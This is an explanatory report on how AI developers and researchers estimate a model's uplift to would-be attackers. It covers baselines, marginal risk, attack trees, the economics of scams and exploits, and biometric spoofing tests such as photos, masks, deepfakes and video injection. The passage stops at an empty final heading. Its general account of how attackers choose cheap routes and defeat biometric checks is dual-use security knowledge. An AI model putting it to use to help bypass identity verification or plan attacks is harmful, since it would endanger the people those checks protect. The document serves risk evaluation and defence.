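# Weighting cheap, low-skill attacks when estimating how much AI helps misuse

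## What uplift means and what it is compared with

Companies that build large AI models test, usually before release, whether someone could misuse them to run scams, break into computers or, in the most extreme case, plan an attack with a chemical or biological weapon. The results help the companies decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to add. Governments and outside researchers run similar tests.

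Researchers call the help that a model gives a would-be attacker *uplift*. It is the difference between what the attacker can do with the model and without it, and the tester has to decide what the attacker would use without it. The alternatives include search engines, published manuals, software that does much of the work, and other companies' models. Some of these cost next to nothing. Some people think testers should measure a model's help against the cheapest alternative, while others think testers should look first for the most sophisticated harm a model could make possible. The disagreement matters in practice because the same people doing the same task with the same model can show a large uplift or almost none, depending on what the tester compares the model with.

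### The terms

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than without it. The *baseline* is the situation without the model under test. One possible baseline is the *cheapest existing route*, the least costly way a given attacker could already cause the same harm.

Usage in the field is looser than this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects definitions that contradict one another. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, tied the word to bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the change in performance from one model version to the next. Other definitions specify the baseline. For example, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful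 uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. A figure for "uplift" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it is based on.

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond a stated baseline. It depends on uplift, but also on how many people try, what defences they meet and how much damage follows. A model that made someone much faster at writing scam emails would add little risk if spam filters caught all the emails. Marginal risk is easier to estimate than total risk because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, which leaves little evidence for estimating total risk directly (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*).

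Two common kinds of test do not measure uplift. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, for example how many expert-level questions it answers correctly. It does not show whether attackers would use the ability or what damage would follow. In *red teaming*, testers deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that testers tend to stop as soon as the harmful content appears, and rarely report what a motivated person could have done with ordinary web search. To measure uplift, someone has to attempt the task without the model.

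### Two separate choices

A tester has to decide what to compare the model with and which attackers and harms to test. People often argue about these two decisions as if they were one.

Uplift is measured against a baseline, which can be no assistance, web search, ready-made tools or other AI models. Williams and colleagues add human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, and the developer's own previous model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers have not settled on one baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that their safety policies are inconsistent even on whether the baseline includes existing AI.

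Keeping the baseline fixed also takes some work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes trials whose organisers try to keep the control group from using AI by giving it only "2023 level online resources". But search engines now include AI in their results, and participants can use a chatbot at home. Either would probably raise the control group's score and reduce the measured uplift.

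None of this determines which harms to test. Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied participants with little training but looked only for severe harm. It examined planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, and every scenario aimed at 100 casualties or more. For chemistry and biology, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have completed a major or minor in the field. The control group could use the internet through a traditional search engine, and uplift meant the gain over such public tools.

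The design does not fully test the cheapest existing route, because the organisers assigned each participant a type of weapon and a target. Web search was the cheap way to plan that attack, but the comparison leaves out any cheaper way to achieve a similar end.

### One task, three baselines

An invented example shows how much the comparison matters. Suppose a person completes a harmful task 2% of the time with no help, 10% with web search, 30% with a ready-made tool, and 32% with the model under test.

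| Baseline (invented numbers) | Success at baseline | Success with the model | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 2% | 32% | 30 percentage points | 16 times |
| Web search | 10% | 32% | 22 percentage points | 3.2 times |
| Ready-made tool | 30% | 32% | 2 percentage points | 1.07 times |

An evaluator who used the top row would report that the model raises the chance of success from almost zero to a third. One who used the bottom row would report that it adds almost nothing, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly.

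Which row applies depends on the attacker, because a tool is not a valid baseline for someone who will never find it. The model adds 2 points for an attacker who knows about the tool and can get and run it, and 22 points for one who has only web search. If attackers are split evenly between these two situations, the average gain is 12 points, which doesn't describe either group.

The baseline also affects how easily a trial can detect uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend trials with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, at the usual 5% significance level. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, that requires roughly 35 people in each group to tell 32% from 2%, and about 14,000 in each to tell 32% from 30%. Among the published trials they list, those that report a headcount had between 24 and 100 participants in total. Trials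 of that size, run against a strong baseline, will usually miss a small uplift, so a result of "no significant difference" does not show that the uplift is zero.

The last two columns of the table show absolute uplift, which is the success rate with the model minus the baseline rate, and relative uplift, which is the success rate with the model divided by the baseline rate. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio, which has no units and so can be compared across studies that score performance differently. If a person could not do the task at all without the model, the baseline is zero and the ratio is infinite. They treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny.

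However, ratios are a poor guide to the amount of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In another invented example, a model that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% has a ratio of 5 and adds 0.4 percentage points, while one that raises it from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5 and adds 20 percentage points.

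Ratios are also unstable when the unaided success rate is near zero. If none of 25 unaided people succeed, the true rate could still be as high as 11%, so an "infinite" uplift may only reflect a small control group. When performance is measured by an expert's mark for a written plan, doubling the mark need not double the chance that the plan would work.

### The marginal risk framework

Much of the present debate goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. Open foundation models are general-purpose models whose weights, the learned numbers that determine their output, anyone can download. A developer cannot recall such a model once copies are out, and by default cannot see what people do with it. Critics had warned that this would help scammers, hackers and bioterrorists. Kapoor and colleagues asked how much risk these models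 add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They adapted a method from computer security and set out six steps:

1. **Threat identification.** Name the misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm society already faces without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Describe what already stands in the way, such as spam filters or criminal law.
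4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Given the two previous steps, show what the model adds. If a model recites biology that is already on Wikipedia, it duplicates a risk that exists.
5. **Ease of defending against new risks.** Ask how defences could adapt, including with the help of AI.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the analysis takes for granted, for instance about future models or how quickly attackers adapt.

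They then graded seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. On the fourth step, four studies offered no evidence, two offered some and one met the standard.

Gopal and colleagues (2023) described a clear threat, that untrained people could obtain pandemic pathogens, but did not compare the model's help with information already on the internet. Musser (2023) showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. Kapoor and colleagues objected that distributing propaganda probably costs much more than writing it, and that Musser had not counted this cost. Hazell (2023), on personalised scam emails, contrasts with the Amazon study. It examined an everyday harm by attackers with little skill, but did not analyse whether open models would help them get past existing email defences. A focus on low-skill attacks therefore does not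 guarantee a sound baseline.

The seven studies are a small, hand-picked sample, and the graders had written the marking scheme themselves. They cautioned that a study with an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot establish on its own that open models increase the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for the job and defenders could use the new models as well. That judgement was about the models of early 2024, and by May 2026 RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) referred to the first real-world cases of misuse. They judged the marginal risk considerable for a crude, low-skill harm, faked sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software could already produce such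 images, but open models adapted to a particular person made them much easier for non-experts to produce.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers centre their calculations on marginal risk. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

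### The case for each position

The argument for starting from the cheapest existing route is that withholding a model or adding safeguards can prevent only the harm that attackers would not have caused anyway. If a scammer can get the same result from a tool that costs a few dollars, restricting the model inconveniences honest users without protecting anyone. Without this comparison, a test also cannot distinguish a dangerous model from one that only repeats what is in a library, which any capable model can do. The method is more than a way to excuse models, since the image case shows that it can also reveal a large added risk in ordinary abuse, which testers looking for sophisticated weapons would miss.

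*Worst-case testing* looks for the most severe or sophisticated harm a model could enable. Its supporters argue from the consequences of being wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues, who otherwise favor comparison with conventional tools, hold that missing a model that helps a malicious person cross a catastrophic threshold is worse than raising a false alarm. Defenders can learn from the record of common attacks, but a mass-casualty attack may have no useful precedent. A model's most serious contribution could be a route that no attacker has today, which a list of existing routes would not include. Kapoor and colleagues partly concede this point, since their framework does not account for risks that nobody has any prior understanding of.

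Testers must also account for attackers who are more persistent than they are. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for conservative assessment because other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the developer put into assessing the risk. The policy makes an exception for AI research, where the company doubts that anyone will try much harder than it does. A developer who underestimates a model and releases its weights cannot take it back. A baseline that includes other AI models also rises as those models improve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that total risk could then grow exponentially, even though each new model looks acceptable compared with earlier ones.

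## How attackers choose the cheapest route that works

Comparing a model with the cheapest existing route makes sense only if attackers would take that route. Most of the theory behind this assumption comes from computer security, where defenders can't block every attack and have to decide which ones to worry about. The theory is fairly convincing for criminals who attack many people for money, but weaker for other attackers, including some who could do the most harm.

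### Attack trees

In *Attack Trees* (1999), the security specialist Bruce Schneier described a simple way to find the cheapest attack on a system. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top of a diagram, lists the ways to achieve it underneath, and breaks each of these into smaller steps. In Schneier's example, a burglar who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or install the safe badly so that it opens easily later. To learn the combination, the burglar can find it written down or get it from someone who knows it, for instance through bribery, threats or eavesdropping.

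The analyst then estimates the cost of each step at the bottom of the diagram and works upward with two rules:

- Where any one of several options is enough, the cost is that of the cheapest option.
- Where the attacker needs all of several steps, the cost is their sum.

Eavesdropping is an example of the second rule because the burglar has to both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination. If listening in cost $25,000 and getting the owner to say it cost $45,000 (both figures are invented), eavesdropping would cost $70,000.

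In Schneier's own figures, which are also only illustrative, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. A burglar without such equipment can therefore open it for $20,000, however expensive the other methods are. Suppose the defender pays that person a higher salary, so that the bribe would have to be $80,000. The burglar would switch to the next cheapest method, which costs $60,000 and is presumably hiring thugs to make threats. Raising the price of the bribe by $60,000 thus raises the cost of opening the safe by only $40,000.

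The same arithmetic gives the value of a new route to the attacker. If the cheapest existing route costs C and the new one costs c, then

saving = max(0, C − c)

A new way to open the safe saves the burglar money only if it costs less than the $20,000 bribe. A $15,000 method would save $5,000, but a $50,000 method would save nothing. The same rule applies to help with a single step. If an AI model did the listening for free, the cost of eavesdropping would fall from $70,000 to $45,000, but the bribe would still be cheaper.

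Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. He judged that the length of its encryption keys, which users at the time worried about, was probably among the least important things for the program's security. He pointed out that an attacker could more easily read the message off the recipient's screen or record the passphrase as the recipient typed it. Someone who tested only the most sophisticated attack, breaking the encryption, would have missed the likely ones.

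*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* lists the cheapest, most likely and most damaging attacks as separate measures, and these may be on different branches of an attack tree. An analyst therefore needs a reason to think attackers care mainly about cost before concluding that the cheapest attack is the most likely.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that the traditional textbook model of security can't describe the internet. That model assumes a determined attacker who will try everything, so the defender has to block everything. But the internet then had about two billion users, who would outnumber even two million attackers a thousand to one. Most users also ignore most security advice and escape regular harm, which is hard to explain if someone is trying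 every attack on each of them.

Herley instead assumes an attacker who has to make a profit, so the average gain from an attack must exceed its full cost, including the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money. This last step is often the hard one. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen password still needs an accomplice to pass the money on in a form the bank can't recover. Herley argues that the supply of accomplices, not passwords, limits this kind of theft.

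An attack can work on one person and still be unprofitable at scale. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of using the name of someone's dog to get into their bank account. This may occasionally work, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, put this into a formula. Suppose a fraction d of the population would eventually hand over money. Each of these people yields a net profit G, and each attempt on anyone else wastes C. Attacking everyone is profitable only if

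d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable victims, for example, attacking everyone is profitable only if a success earns more than 99 times what a failure costs. Otherwise the attacker has to pick out the viable victims, which gets much harder as they become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a success earns nine times the cost of a failure, and the attacker can tell a viable victim from a non-viable one 90% of the time. When 10% of people are viable, the most profitable strategy is to attack about 82% of the viable victims. When 1% are viable, it is to attack 34% of them. A tenfold drop in viable victims therefore reduces the number of actual victims 24-fold.

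Herley used this to explain why scam emails are so implausible. In one online catalogue of emails promising a share of a fortune, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, even though many people associate Nigeria with this scam. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long and laborious correspondence. An absurd story puts off people who would otherwise see through the scam only after wasting the scammer's time. On this account, a more convincing email would reduce profit even though it would bring in more replies.

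If that is right, some tests of AI models measure the wrong thing. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make this point about studies of whether language models can write convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. They suggest that researchers should perhaps test whether models can write suspicious emails that select the best victims.

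However, Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* suggests instead that beginners use the Nigerian story because it is cheap and familiar. A small number of better emails might be more profitable, in which case a model that writes well could be quite valuable to beginners.

The evidence is better for attacks against software. An exploit, a working method for taking advantage of a software flaw, takes a lot of effort to build but little to reuse. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, therefore predict that mass attackers will keep using an old exploit until too many of their targets have installed the fix. They tested this on about two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec. As predicted, attackers mostly used a single exploit for each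 version of a program and preferred flaws that were easy to exploit. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

The main exception was a pair of flaws in one version of Internet Explorer, both of which attackers exploited heavily. One exploit's code was little more than a rearranged copy of the other's, so writing it took almost no extra work.

The statistical model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked, and all the data come from one company's customers. Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge a rival explanation, that few people have the skill to write exploits, although they think the active underground market in exploits counts against it. The two explanations have similar implications for AI. If an AI model made exploits easy to write, or let many more people write them, attackers would have less reason to keep using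 old ones. The Internet Explorer case suggests that attackers add a new exploit when doing so takes almost no effort.

### The attacks researchers study

Machine-learning security is a cautionary example of researchers ignoring the effort and expense of an attack. Over the past decade or so, they have written thousands of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Many of the methods for making these inputs compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would shift the model's output. Computing a gradient directly requires access to the model's internals.

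Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for criminals who use gradients to fool machine-learning systems. They found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They then obtained data from a security company that uses machine learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the company's system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

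In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winner was the last. Research on adversarial machine learning usually measures what an attack requires by counting queries, which leaves out the time people spend. Of 88 papers on the subject at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

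This does not prove the claim in the title, and the paper's presentation states, "We cannot prove it (yet)." An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. The sample of phishing pages has a similar gap because it contains only pages the detector was unsure about, which excludes any that fooled it completely. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes real phishers who get past machine-learning detectors using knowledge of their trade rather than the techniques in the literature. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites work by Apruzzese to support the statement that no gradient-based attack has been confirmed. The evidence is consistent with attackers using the simplest method that works, but it does not show whether they would still avoid sophisticated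 methods if these became easy.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda see a risk of the same mistake in research on language models. US reports of phishing did not rise much in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and another count fell sharply when a provider of free web addresses shut down. From this they infer that writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back. In an attack tree, writing the emails is a step that already took little effort, so reducing that effort hardly changes the total for the attack. They allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools, which figures from 2023 cannot rule out.

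### When cost is a poor guide

Cost predicts behaviour best when attackers want money, make many attempts and can easily switch to another victim or method. If they keep choosing expensive routes, they will lose money and probably stop. Herley notes that if the gain were infinite or the cost zero, the need for profit would rule out no attacks, and the defender would again have to block them all. He confined his argument to crime for money and left other attacks as an open question.

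An attack may be more expensive or difficult for one attacker than for another with the same goal. Schneier notes that organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison, while bored graduate students usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a textbook passage on attack trees, adds that estimates based on hiring help don't fit attackers who already have the skills, and that time may be a better measure than money for them. In the safe example, the new $50,000 method saves $10,000 for a burglar who has nobody to bribe and would otherwise pay $60,000, but it is useless to one who can arrange the $20,000 bribe.

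The cheapest route also changes when defenders respond. Once a higher salary raises the bribe to $80,000, the $50,000 method becomes the cheapest. The higher salary then adds only $30,000 to the cost of opening the safe, instead of the $40,000 it would have added without the model. A model can therefore give attackers no help when it is tested and still weaken a defence that someone puts in place a year later. Böhme and Moore, whom Herley cites, model a defender that spends most on protecting against the attack with the lowest expected cost. They find that it can be rational to underinvest until threats materialise. That seems reasonable for fraud but much less so for mass-casualty attacks.

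Some attackers want a particular target, which can make sense even when their motive is profit. Herley argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that effort spent on individual victims is profitable when a few of them are visibly worth far more than the rest. Allodi and colleagues leave out the specialised groups that pursue a few valuable targets and have the resources to find flaws nobody else knows about. These groups account for a small fraction of attacks but could cause a much larger share of the damage.

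Other attackers want a particular outcome, such as mass casualties. They may still prefer a cheap way to achieve it, but they won't switch to a different crime to save money. An attack tree has one goal at the top, and email fraud is not a branch of a tree whose goal is a biological attack, so the low cost of fraud doesn't show how much a model would help with the weapon. The right comparison is with the cheapest route to the weapon that this attacker could complete. If there isn't one, C is in effect infinite, and a model that opened up even an expensive route would make a very large difference. An attacker who expects only one chance may also care more about reliability than cost.

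Lower costs can also lead to more attacks of the same kind. In Herley's formula, if a success earns 99 times what a failure costs, attacking everyone is profitable once more than 1% of people are viable victims. If the cost of a failure falls to a tenth, the threshold drops to about 0.1%. A model that corresponded with people who answer scam emails might have this effect without making the scam more sophisticated. Herley described the extreme case at a 2010 workshop covered in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. He said "you attack everyone as often as possible" when rewards grow in line with the number of victims and costs grow more slowly.

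A test that measures only whether an attempt succeeds would miss this, because the success rate could stay the same while the number of attempts multiplied. Lukošiūtė and Swanda therefore assess savings on existing operations, the ability to attack many people at once and the entry of less skilled attackers as separate factors. Scammers would also have less reason to write an absurd first email if replies from sceptical people took little work to handle, and convincing text could then become useful to them.

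## How biometric testing ranks attacks by effort

Laboratories that test biometric security have for years ranked attacks by the time, skill and equipment they take. Companies pay them to try to fool face, fingerprint and voice systems, for example by showing a phone a photograph of its owner's face to see whether it unlocks. The laboratories usually start with the easiest attacks, test those thoroughly, and often leave out the most demanding. This is a useful precedent for testing AI misuse in the same order, although the two kinds of test measure different things.

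### What the tests measure

A *presentation attack* is an attempt to fool a sensor by showing it something false, such as a photograph or a mask. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing defences against these attacks. Its current edition, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), groups the false objects into *attack species*. Objects in the same species are made the same way but imitate different people. Photos of 15 people printed on the same model of printer would be one species, and silicone masks of the same 15 people would be another.

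Three of the standard's error rates matter here:

- **Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER).** The share of attacks with one species that the detector wrongly takes for a genuine person.
- **Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER).** The share of genuine people's attempts that the detector wrongly takes for attacks.
- **Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR).** The share of impostor attacks with one species that the whole system accepts.

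The APCER measures only the part of the system that detects false objects. The IAPAR is usually more relevant for a finished product, because a mask can pass as a living face but not look enough like the victim to unlock anything. Testers also need the BPCER, because a detector that rejected everybody would stop every attack but be useless. Busch, who leads an ISO/IEC working group on biometrics, recommends in *Presentation Attack Detection* (2024) reporting how often a system rejects genuine users when a fixed share of attacks, such as 5%, gets through. Busch also warns against using the equal error rate, which reduces both kinds of error to one number.

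### Why the average is misleading

Testers report the error rate for each species separately because attackers can choose which one to use. ISO/IEC give an example with two systems and ten species. The first system detects every attack with nine of the species and none with the tenth, for an overall rate of 90%. The second detects 85% of attacks with each species. Anyone who discovers the tenth species can get past the first system every time, so the first system is less secure than the second unless something prevents attackers from using that species.

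The average also depends on which species the laboratory picks. According to ISO/IEC, a laboratory could easily define tens of thousands of species of artificial fingerprint from current materials alone, so it may be impossible to find a representative set. A laboratory that tested ten species and then added ten that never work would halve the average error rate without making the product any safer.

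The standard therefore has a measure based on the most successful species at a given *attack potential*, a rating of the effort an attack requires. A product can have one figure for attacks that almost anyone could manage and another for attacks that need an expert. Each figure estimates how well an attacker at that level could do by choosing the best available method. Attack trees are based on similar reasoning.

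### How evaluators rate effort

The ratings come from the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of computer products. ISO/IEC 19989 extends this framework to biometric systems, as BSI's *Information security criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems framework* explains. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook of an industry group that promotes signing in without passwords, lists six factors from an earlier European project:

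- **Time**, from a day or less to more than a month.
- **Expertise**, from a layman to several experts in different fields.
- **Knowledge of the product**, from public information to closely guarded secrets.
- **Access to the product**, from easy to difficult.
- **Equipment**, from standard to custom-made.
- **Access to the victim's biometric data**, from immediate to difficult. A photo on social media is easy to get, for example, while a detailed 3D record of someone's face is not.

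Evaluators can score these factors separately for working out an attack and for repeating it. A 2024 working draft of a European specification, CEN's *Personal identification — European requirements for biometric products* (2024), shows how this works. Each factor adds points in both phases, and a higher total means a more demanding attack. The person repeating the attack starts with whatever instructions and automatic tools came out of the first phase. Some of the draft's points for time and expertise are as follows:

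| Factor | Points for working out the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than one day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than 25 days | 6 | 8 |
| Layman | 0 | 0 |
| Expert | 5 | 4 |

Suppose an expert spends 20 working days finding an attack that a layman can then repeat in under an hour. On these two factors, the attack gets 6 + 5 + 0 + 0 = 11 points. Now suppose an expert finds a different attack in less than a day, but repeating it takes an expert most of a day. This attack gets 1 + 5 + 3 + 4 = 13 points. It counts as more demanding, even though the expert found it much faster, because repeating it takes more time and skill.

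As with software exploits, the distinction matters because one expert could make the first attack usable by all ordinary criminals. A rating that counted only the expert's 20 days would make the attack look too difficult for them.

In the draft, an attack is rated "basic" if it scores 10 to 19 points and "high" if it scores 40 or more, and it gets no rating below 10. Evaluators can also mark a factor as "not practical" if they think only a powerful organisation, such as an intelligence agency, could manage it. A single such mark puts the whole attack in that category.

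The points look more precise than they are. A reviewer commented in the draft that time and expertise are linked, since an expert will usually work faster, and doubted that the two scales fit together. The rule for combining factors can also matter more than the points. The FIDO Alliance sorts attacks into three levels instead of adding points, and an attack belongs to the highest level that any one factor reaches. An attack that took an expert less than an hour to work out and less than an hour to repeat would be in FIDO's top level because it needs an expert. In the European draft, it would get only 9 points for time and expertise, which is too few for any rating unless other factors added more.

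### The FIDO tests

The FIDO Alliance certifies biometric components of devices, such as the fingerprint reader in a phone, and services that check a person's identity remotely by comparing a selfie with an identity document. Its attack tests focus on attacks "which require minimal expertise". To sort them, it drops two of the six factors. It assumes that information about the product is public and access is easy, since an attacker can simply buy one. It also ignores the difference between working out an attack and repeating it. The levels that result are roughly these:

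| Level | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Example for face systems | Species tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman | Standard | A photo | 6 |
| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | A video of the victim | 8 |
| C | More than a week | Expert | Specialised or custom-made | A silicone mask | 0 |

The laboratory tailors four of the eight Level B species to the product's technology. It recruits 15 people and prepares one false object per person for each of the 14 species, or 210 objects. It then tries each object ten times, for 150 attempts per species and 2,100 in all.

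A device component passes at the higher standard if no species gets through more than 7% of the time, and at the lower standard if none does so more than 15% of the time. With 150 attempts per species, the higher standard allows at most 10 errors per species and the lower allows 22.

Remote identity checks have to meet the 7% limit for each species and a 4% limit across all species. The overall limit allows 84 errors in 2,100 attempts, or 83 if it is read strictly, because one clause of the requirements is worded as "less than 4%". A service that made the maximum 10 errors on every species would make 140 in total, so to meet the overall limit it has to average no more than 6 per species.

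The overall limit would not be enough on its own, as two imaginary services show:

| Invented results | Uneven service | Even service |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on one cheap photo species | 50 of 150 (33%) | 5 of 150 (3.3%) |
| Errors on each of the other 13 species | 1 of 150 (0.7%) | 5 of 150 (3.3%) |
| Errors on all species | 63 of 2,100 (3.0%) | 70 of 2,100 (3.3%) |
| Overall limit of 84 | Pass | Pass |
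| Limit of 10 per species | Fail | Pass |

The uneven service has the better average, but an attacker with the right kind of photo would get in one time in three, so the service would fail under the per-species limit. According to the document's revision history, a January 2018 draft of FIDO's rules was less strict. It allowed up to half of the attacks with some species to succeed, as long as the success rate for most species stayed below 20%.

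A system that passes the test still leaves a determined attacker with a fair chance of getting in. The FIDO Alliance limits remote identity checks to five tries. If each try had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker would get in within five tries about 30% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because an object that fails once is more likely to fail again.

Chance also affects the result of a test of this size. If a species' true success rate were 10%, 150 independent attempts would still produce 10 or fewer errors about one time in ten. The attempts involve only 15 people, so they are not really independent, and the uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests.

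### iBeta's levels

The American laboratory iBeta also tests products against ISO/IEC 30107-3, but more explicitly by cost. According to iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, its testers have to work within these limits:

| Level | Time | Tester's experience | Cost cap | Attacks that may succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours per species or subject | None needed | $30 | 0% |
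| 2 | 2 to 4 days per species or subject | At least one earlier test of this kind | $300 | 1% |
| 3 | 7 days per species, 4 days per subject | At least ten earlier tests and 16 hours of research | Looser than Level 2 | 5% |

iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) states that a product must complete Level 1 before it can attempt Level 2. A company therefore can't skip the cheap photos and advertise that its product stops expensive masks. The pass limits also get looser as attacks get harder. iBeta gives no reason for this, but the effect is that a cheap attack counts more heavily than an expensive one. A single success at Level 1 means failure, while one success in 20 is acceptable at Level 3.

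A perfect score at Level 1 does not prove that the attacks never work. Testers aim for 150 attacks per species when they test only whether the product can spot a false object. If none of these succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. iBeta also fails products that reject more than 15% of genuine people at the lower levels, or more than 10% at Level 3. There was originally no limit, so a company could have passed by making its product reject almost everyone.

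These levels are iBeta's. ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test and report but does not define what counts as a pass. iBeta caused some of the confusion by stating in its 2022 brochure that the ISO standard "establishes two main levels". In a 2021 Biometric Update interview, *Biometric PAD standards in competition against spoof attacks, not each other*, Stephanie Schuckers of Clarkson University, who played a key role in developing the standards, explained that the levels are not part of ISO 30107. She and Elaine Newton had devised them for a document by the US standards agency NIST. The FIDO Alliance then adopted them, and iBeta uses a similar idea. A claim that a product has passed "ISO Level 2" therefore means little without the name of the laboratory.

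Schuckers also gave a practical reason to leave out the hardest attacks: testing them is very expensive, and perhaps only a nation-state would carry them out. Busch shows a custom silicone mask from 2018 that cost more than $3,000, ten times what iBeta's testers may spend at Level 2.

iBeta had no Level 3 at the time of that interview. It introduced one for face systems in 2025, after clients asked for it and its staff saw attackers becoming more sophisticated, according to a sponsored article, Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*. The first product passed in January 2026, and two more had passed by the end of April. For most of the time that iBeta has been issuing letters, then, even its best result said nothing about well-funded attackers.

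### Deepfakes and injected video

An effort rating becomes outdated when somebody finds an easier way to carry out the attack. Schuckers pointed out in 2021 that nobody had considered deepfakes some years earlier, and asked where they would fit into the levels. In August 2023, the FIDO Alliance added deepfake video to its tests in version 3.1 of its requirements. Its current rules put deepfakes made with cheap, readily available tools in Level A or Level B, depending on how much material of the victim they need. Deepfakes made with more sophisticated tools are in Level C, which laboratories don't test.

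The same kind of attack can therefore fall into any of the three levels, depending on the software available. As good tools become cheaper, a layman can carry out attacks that used to need an expert. The FIDO Alliance expects this and plans to revise its ratings as information about attacks spreads. Until it does, a certificate may describe a product's resistance to the attacks that were easy when the ratings were set.

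All these tests involve showing something to a camera or another sensor. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false video directly into the system. ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover this. For remote identity checks, the FIDO Alliance requires companies to document their protections against injection, but the laboratory only has to check the documents. The alliance says future versions may require the laboratory to attempt an attack.

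Injection attacks are now getting their own standards. The European specification CEN/TS 18099 will be the starting point for an international standard, according to a news item on the FIDO Alliance website. That standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, excludes presentation attacks, so a company that wants assurance about both will need two tests. NIST has also added requirements on injection to its digital identity guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

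This looks like the switching between routes that the theory of attack cost predicts. Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* describes injection as the industry's main fear in 2026. It quotes an expert at Ingenium, a testing company, who considers defences against presentation attacks "fairly mature at this point". But the evidence for switching is thin. Ingenium sells injection tests, and attacks on both routes could have increased just because more people now prove their identity online.

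### What AI evaluators can borrow

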